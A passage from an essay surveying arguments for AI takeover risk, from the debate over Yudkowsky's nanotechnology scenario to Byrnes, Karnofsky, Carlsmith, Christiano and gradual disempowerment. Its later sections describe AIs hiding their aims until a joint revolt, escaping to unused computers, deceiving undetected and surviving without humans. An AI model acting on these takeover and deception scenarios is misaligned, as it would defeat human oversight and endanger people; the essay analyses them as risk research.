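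Leplen called nanotechnology a *burdensome detail*, which usually makes a story more believable but less probable, as in the conjunction fallacy. Leplen thought that for scientists, nanotechnology also made the story less believable. To somebody who arranged atoms for a living, building a molecular assembler from a few bottles of chemicals sounded like making Lego models by shaking the box while blindfolded, and seemed less likely than superhuman AI itself.

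Leplen was therefore nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. Anyone who read about the step from a clever computer to nanobots too early might dismiss everything else as science fiction, as leplen would have done without already trusting Yudkowsky's other writing. Physicists and others who notice when an explanation skips the physics were the most likely to be put off, and they were probably the people the movement most wanted to attract.

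This seems sound as advice about persuasion, but as a point about probability it needs a qualification, because an example doesn't have to be part of the conclusion. Seeing one winning line for the opponent may convince a chess player who doubts that a position is lost, even though the opponent might win in some other way. The line makes the general claim more believable without making it more specific. But if any move in it is illegal, the line proves nothing, and the player may reasonably start to doubt the other lines the same person suggests.

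One reader had always understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would either invent some powerful new technology or use an existing one very effectively. This reader wrote that nanotechnology was just one of a dozen such possibilities, so the chance that at least one would work was pretty high. As with Yudkowsky's alternative routes to nanotechnology, this holds only if the methods can fail for different reasons. If each of the twelve had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be a 72% chance that at least one worked. But suppose they all require the AI to get results without much experimenting, there is a 20% chance that it can, and each method then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each method still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 20%.

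Kruel and leplen both doubted nanotechnology. Kruel concluded that an AI without nanotechnology would not be much worse than other dangers, while leplen thought the danger would be just as great and that leaving nanotechnology out made it easier to explain.

### "Diamondoid bacteria"

The dispute revived after Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which imagined an AI killing everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", microbe-sized machines made of diamond-like material. Readers disagreed about whether he meant this literally or as a stand-in for any technology an AI might invent.

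One reader had assumed that nanotechnology was only an example, and asked Yudkowsky about it in a discussion under a post by Drexler. Yudkowsky replied that "we basically know it's possible", so he did mean it as a claim about what is possible. He said that existing biology, physics and design work gave high confidence that machines could be built with strong bonds throughout, and that these would be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. The reader warned him that several sceptical posts rejected the whole argument for AI risk largely because of his "leaps of faith" about nanotechnology.

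Yudkowsky's defenders read the example as a lower bound. He isn't as clever as a superintelligence and can't know what it would do, but he has read *Nanosystems*, so he knows of at least one thing it could do. On this reading, the AI may well use a different method, but it will be one that works at least as well. This is a reasonable way to argue, but a lower bound, unlike a placeholder, has to be achievable within the time the story allows. The argument therefore needs both the possibility premise and the speed premise, even if no AI ever builds a diamondoid bacterium.

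In another debate, a critic objected that the scientific term suggests researchers have studied such machines, and thought it would be more honest to speak vaguely of something like a very powerful nanofactory. A defender replied that the literature was meant to make it plausible that a million superintelligences could work out a recipe in a year, not to provide the recipe itself. The defender thought that a galaxy full of superintelligences could surely do it, and that if so, a million probably could too.

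The defender also proposed a way to estimate the chance, in which the first tenfold increase in research effort has a 5% chance of being enough and each further tenfold increase adds 5% of the remaining probability. On these figures, a thousandfold increase has a 14% chance of success, and an increase by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, which a galaxy might manage, has a 64% chance. So somebody using the defender's method can think the galaxy would probably succeed and the million probably wouldn't. The critic made a similar point, saying that Earth has limited computers and materials and no laboratories on the necessary scale, and that somebody would have to build those laboratories before the nanotechnology existed to help.

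They also disagreed about when the AI would need nanotechnology. The critic pointed out that if an AI can invent nanotechnology only after defeating humanity, nanotechnology can't explain how the AI wins. The defender had never assumed that nanotechnology came first, and thought AIs were more likely to develop it at some point while still on Earth than before a takeover. For this defender, P(*N*) could be very low without much effect on the risk. This view is coherent, but it gives up nanotechnology's role in the 2008 chapter as the way the AI gets its power.

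### Where an example is not enough

A hard takeoff in physical power almost requires nanotechnology, but the first-try claim requires only an AI that can take over and then do without people. An AI that reached that point slowly, by other means, could be just as hard to correct afterwards.

Whether nanotechnology is feasible matters more when a plan depends on it than when it is only an example. The reader who questioned Yudkowsky under Drexler's post readily accepted it as an example of what a hostile AI might do, since a general intelligence would surely think of something as good. In the pivotal act, however, the makers of an AI ask it for nanomachines to stop rival projects. This is attractive partly because an AI might design such machines without knowing much about people. If nanomachines don't work, the makers need another tool, and the reader suspected that nobody could design one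 that worked without thinking about minds. An AI that has to understand people to do its job is also better placed to deceive them, so the pivotal act could lose its main safety feature.

The distinction also matters for policy. One participant in a later discussion complained that people use the name "AI risk" for both sudden takeovers and a slow loss of human influence, although hardly any measure would help with both. Another estimated how long international restrictions on AI would delay a takeover. Suppose the world consists of ten equally powerful blocs, and nine of them restrict AI. An AI in the tenth starts with a tenth of the world's resources, so it needs a little over three extra doublings to make up for the other nine. If its industry doubles every week, as it might with nanotechnology, the restrictions delay the takeover by about three weeks, compared with more than three years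 if it doubles every year.

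## The case for AI risk without nanotechnology

Many later arguments for AI risk omit strong nanotechnology or mention it only in passing. But an AI that takes power from people still needs some means of doing so, and it must eventually either manage without people or keep them under control. How it does these things largely determines how much time people have to correct a mistake.

### A fast takeoff on ordinary hardware

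The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects something close to the takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2008. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group will build an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent before the rest of the world can prepare. He admits that most of his colleagues consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted by events.

Byrnes doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to find a different method that learns more like the brain does. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has roughly the same structure throughout. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He guesses that an AI with human ability and speed could train and run on about one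 gaming graphics card.

Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research. By his account, Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects it to take two years at most, and thinks it might take as little as a week, in a single training run. He thinks a cautious group with a big lead could delay this by months, but not by years.

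In this story the AI doesn't have to improve itself. Byrnes argues that by the time it is good enough at AI research to improve itself, it will already be far better than people at everything else. In terms of Bostrom's formula, most people who expect a sharp takeoff think that AIs will put enormous effort into further improvements, while Byrnes thinks the improvements will take very little effort.

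The AI doesn't need nanotechnology either. Its power comes from what Byrnes calls "free energy", meaning opportunities that nobody has used yet, such as profitable businesses nobody has started and chips nobody has secured against hackers. A cleverer AI will find more of these. Weaker AIs might use some of them up first, but Byrnes thinks that even if progress came in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it. Byrnes mentions nanotechnology only once, as something such an AI might make.

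If Byrnes is right, the first-try claim holds almost unchanged, because people would have very little chance to practise on anything resembling the dangerous AI. The hard takeoff claim holds at the fast end of his range, but two years is much longer than hours to weeks.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed the speed in the first comment under the post. He expects a weaker version of the new method to come first, probably combined with language models and run on a huge number of chips. He thinks somebody would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argued that a simple idea can take a long time to work out. The core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing them took many years of research.

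Greenblatt's other example is Go, where he estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If a project's computing power grew fourfold every year, this would take between two and a half and four years. But a group that had started on a few chips could rent 300 times as many in an afternoon. So Greenblatt's estimate implies a slow takeoff only if the first version already needs most of the chips its makers can get. Greenblatt expects that it will, and Byrnes doesn't.

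Progress in language models makes Byrnes's scenario somewhat less likely. Even if he is right that a better method exists, it will probably arrive in a world with many other capable AIs. He expects it in 5 to 25 years, so his main prediction will stay untested for some time.

### How long an AI would need people

Byrnes gives two replies to the objection that an AI that still needed people would destroy itself by killing them. The first is that the AI could take power quietly and wait a few decades while people built it more chips and robots. The second, which he believes, is that it could kill people after very little preparation and rebuild from what they left behind.

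In a later discussion, another participant argued that much of the danger from AI depends on how easily an AI could solve its supply problems. Strong nanotechnology would solve them. The participant accepted that such technology might be possible but thought developing it would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Until then, the AI would need human industry, and its robots and solar cells would break down within weeks or months if that industry collapsed.

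Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has suddenly died and one AI remains. The AI is about as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search houses and data centres for chips and panels, and each chip they connect can run another copy of the AI. Solar cells work for about 30 years, chips can last for decades, and hundreds of millions of chips already exist. Students have already built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a floor and cook a meal. The AI would take a long time to make new chips, but no humans would be left to put it under time pressure.

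The other participant replied that the power grid would fail within days. That is probably true, but it wouldn't affect an AI that runs on its own solar panels. A gaming graphics card draws about 300 watts, and a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each copy would need four or five panels and a battery, which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop the AI.

How fast the robots could multiply matters more. If two robots could build another two from scrap every three months, and all of them kept doing so, there would be about two million after five years. If each doubling took two years, there would be only about 2,000 after twenty years, when many of the chips would be wearing out. Running a chip industry with 2,000 robots would be very hard, even though Byrnes is right that such an industry could be much simpler than ours. A factory that doesn't have to make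 a profit could use a great many slow machines that are easy to build. No robot today can build a copy of itself from scrap, so nobody knows which doubling time is closer to the truth.

Byrnes has shown that an AI might survive without people or nanotechnology, but not that it could count on surviving. An AI with long-term plans would have good reason to wait until robots ran most of the economy. The other participant thought the hard part of a takeover was automating the economy rather than killing people, and that even a delay of months or years would be very valuable. People could use that time to have better AIs work on alignment.

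An AI could also make correction impossible while it still needed people. Byrnes pointed out that Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with merely human intelligence. Stalin needed millions of farmers and railwaymen throughout his rule, but they couldn't use this to remove him. Byrnes's opponent answered that Stalin had started from a powerful office and needed a long time to outmanoeuvre his rivals. It took him about seven years, from his appointment as General Secretary in 1922 to the defeat of his last serious rivals in 1929. The example therefore weakens the independence premise, since a ruler can depend on people without being under their control, but it doesn't support the idea of a takeover within weeks.

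### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people if there were a great many of them and they worked together. He set aside the question of why they would want to.

The number comes from a peculiarity of modern AI, which is that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> per second. Dividing one by the other gives

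10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

or about 300 million years. So the computing power that trained the AI could afterwards run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times as many as the employees of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

This estimate depends almost entirely on how much computation the training takes. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, enough to run only about 6,300 copies for a year at the same computation per copy. Byrnes's AI would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, enough to run one copy for about six years. It could still reach a population of hundreds of millions, but only by getting hold of other people's chips, whereas Karnofsky's AIs would have their chips from the beginning.

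On the other hand, those chips would all be in data centres that people could switch off. Cold Takes accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, but expects people to solve much of the problem for them. Companies would use AIs throughout the economy for profit, and armies might let them operate weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to win together, as people under an unpopular government may wait for the right moment to revolt. Before then, they would need at least one safe base with its own servers, which human allies could nominally own.

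Restricting AI to a few computers would create a different danger, because any AI that escaped would find enormous amounts of unused computing power. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Institute's 2010 overview, compared this to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

The argument doesn't require a hard takeoff in intelligence, though the number of AIs could jump from one to hundreds of millions as soon as training ended. A version of the first-try claim still applies. Karnofsky expects people to catch individual AIs stealing or lying, and people could learn from each case, but they would have no second chance after a successful revolt. How likely such a revolt is depends on whether AIs with different makers and jobs would join forces. They might if most were copies of a few models with the same faults, but Karnofsky assumes this cooperation rather than arguing for it.

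### Catastrophe without a sudden jump

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that an AI could be dangerous enough with less power than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It would need only a *major strategic advantage*, which he defined as one that lets an AI threaten society with catastrophe, meaning at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain this advantage through a sudden leap in capability, through many AIs improving together, or because people gradually handed power over. The argument therefore does not depend on any single route or technology.

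Ten million people are a little over 0.1% of humanity. After a catastrophe of that size, the survivors would still run the power stations and would have strong reason to shut the AI down. So Sotala's argument makes disaster more plausible but weakens the claim that people get only one try. An AI with a major advantage might still escape punishment by threatening worse harm, or it might weaken society until its advantage became decisive.

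Readers discussed whether an AI could gain such an advantage without nanotechnology after Nate Soares described the world as "brittle" and gave nanotechnology as his example. One asked for other examples. Another suggested that a group about a century ahead in technology could probably dominate everyone else, and that large leads already exist. SpaceX, for instance, puts cargo into orbit for about a tenth of what its cheapest competitor charges. But SpaceX took about two decades to build that lead, and it dominates only the launch business.

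In 2019, Tom Adamczewski observed in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* that the best-known early arguments had relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Many people had since moved to arguments that didn't, but hardly anybody had set out the newer arguments in as much detail.

Carlsmith (2021) made such a case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He thinks the basic argument has stayed the same for him and many others, and has never needed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. His argument concerns AIs that make plans, understand what power would do for them and outperform the best people at important tasks such as science or strategy. He gave each of its six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

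| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Such AIs become possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to make them safe than to make unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
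| 6. That outcome destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He stressed that the figures were unstable. His lowest and highest guesses gave results ranging from about 1% to 40%.

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions nanotechnology, a single dominant AI or the speed of takeoff. He discusses eleven things that could help an AI to gain power, including money, computers, human helpers and secrecy. Another is inventing new technology, which he warns may take laboratories, workers and a lot of time. He adds that humans could lose control without any single AI becoming dominant, just as chimpanzees have no control over the future of the planet even though no one person or government rules all of humanity.

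Carlsmith's figures also show how much nanotechnology could add to the risk. Premise 5 covers most of people's chance to correct the problem, and its 40% probability implies that they would probably stop the AIs even after a trillion dollars of damage. If fast nanotechnology made stopping them impossible, the 40% would become 100% and the total risk would rise from 5% to 13%. Nanotechnology would therefore make the risk at most two and a half times as large, but the risk doesn't depend on it.

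Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the main objection to such arguments in a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes. If progress is gradual, Garfinkel said, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they would then stop building AIs that kept failing in the same horrible way, and would have time to look for solutions.

Carlsmith agrees there would probably be warnings, but he doubts they would be enough. Developers might notice a problem and fail to fix it. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies that nobody detects. More capable AIs would also be better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings might stop just as the danger became greatest. Some developers might also go ahead despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about it in the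 1980s, but climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

The comparison with the climate is a little unfair to Garfinkel because, as Carlsmith admits, an AI that caused a trillion dollars of damage would be much easier to blame than a power station. Carlsmith's point about disappearing warnings is more troubling, because good behaviour would again be poor evidence of an AI's goals. That brings back part of the first-try claim even if AI improves slowly.

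### Losing control gradually

Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong and rejects the usual picture, in which an AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. The AIs get better at this, the measurements look fine, and people slowly lose the ability to steer society towards what they want.

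In the second, some AIs learn to seek influence because it helps them perform well in training. They behave well as long as society is working normally. Then a war or some other crisis makes many of them fail at once, and people can't recover control because they rely on AIs for nearly everything. The loss of control is sudden, although AI may have improved gradually for decades. The AIs gain their power through people's reliance on them, rather than through nanotechnology as in the early texts.

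*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a loss of control in which no AI has to attack or deceive anyone. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to workers.

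AI could end this dependence without anyone wanting it to. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AIs decide, and countries face similar competition. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army would remove that limit.

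Some obvious remedies could make things worse. For example, if the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would depend on the state while it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protecting the economy this way only shifts the burden onto politics, which is under the same pressure.

At first, people might not mind having a smaller share of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to a fifth of its previous size, they would be twice as rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford what they need to live.

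In this argument, ordinary business decisions eventually make the independence premise true, because people build what AIs need to operate without human labour and the AIs don't have to invent it. The argument doesn't need a hard takeoff, and the first-try claim no longer applies to any particular AI. Aligning every AI with its maker's intentions would not be enough, since the trouble comes from AIs doing what competing companies and governments ask of them.

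People would have many chances to change course, but their ability to do so would decline. Suppose labour's share of output started at 60% and fell by a tenth of its value every year. It would be about 35% after five years, 21% after ten and 7% after twenty. In the fifth year, strikes would still be effective and governments would still need workers' taxes. By the twentieth, a strike would hardly matter. No single year would seem critical, so people might put off acting until it was too late.

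*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of danger as unintentional and caused by many actors. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after AI is in use, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AIs produce and how many important decisions AIs make, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

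*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while society changes around it. This is a real weakness, because if most people lost their incomes, a slump or a revolt might come long before AI could replace everyone, and either could cut off the money for new data centres. But if governments still wanted AI for their armies, a slump might only delay its development.

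### Why society might adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because owners had to redesign their factories around it. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to go especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish between what an AI can do and how much power people give it, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AIs.

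If they are right, and if strong nanotechnology takes years to develop, even a very clever AI would still depend on power stations, chip factories and workers that it doesn't control. This also makes ordinary safeguards more useful. If a defence stopped 93% of an AI's escape attempts, an AI that could keep trying without consequences would have a 77% chance of getting out within twenty attempts. But if people noticed the first failure and shut it down, its chance would stay at 7%. The second case is more likely when only a few companies own enough suitable chips to run the AI, since it then has nowhere to go.

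Critics reply that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to careful organisations. In July 2025, an update made the AI on a large social media site call itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This shows that some companies will release AI with little care, but releasing a chatbot doesn't require building new factories. To operate without people, an AI would need robots, power stations and chip plants, which take years to build however reckless their owners are.

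The dependence therefore gives people time, probably years, but it won't last by itself. Each robot factory and automated power station weakens it, and people have good commercial reasons to build them. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes thought an AI could persuade people to allow robot mines and factories more easily and quickly than it could invent self-replicating machines.

The table compares the later arguments with the early one.

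| Argument | What replaces nanotechnology | Takeoff speed required | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early argument (2001–2008) | Nothing | Hours to weeks | Almost none |
| Byrnes | A far more efficient way of learning, and opportunities nobody has used | A week to two years | Very little |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Hundreds of millions of cooperating copies | None, though the number of AIs may jump | Good for single AIs, almost none after a successful revolt |
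| Sotala | Any ability that gives a major advantage | None | Considerable, unless the advantage becomes decisive |
| Carlsmith | Money, computers, human helpers and other ordinary sources of power | None | A 60% chance of stopping the AIs even after $1 trillion of damage |
| Christiano | People's reliance on AI | None, though the end may be sudden | Years, but warnings may be hard to read |
| Kulveit and colleagues | An economy and governments that no longer need people | None | Probably decades, but less each year |
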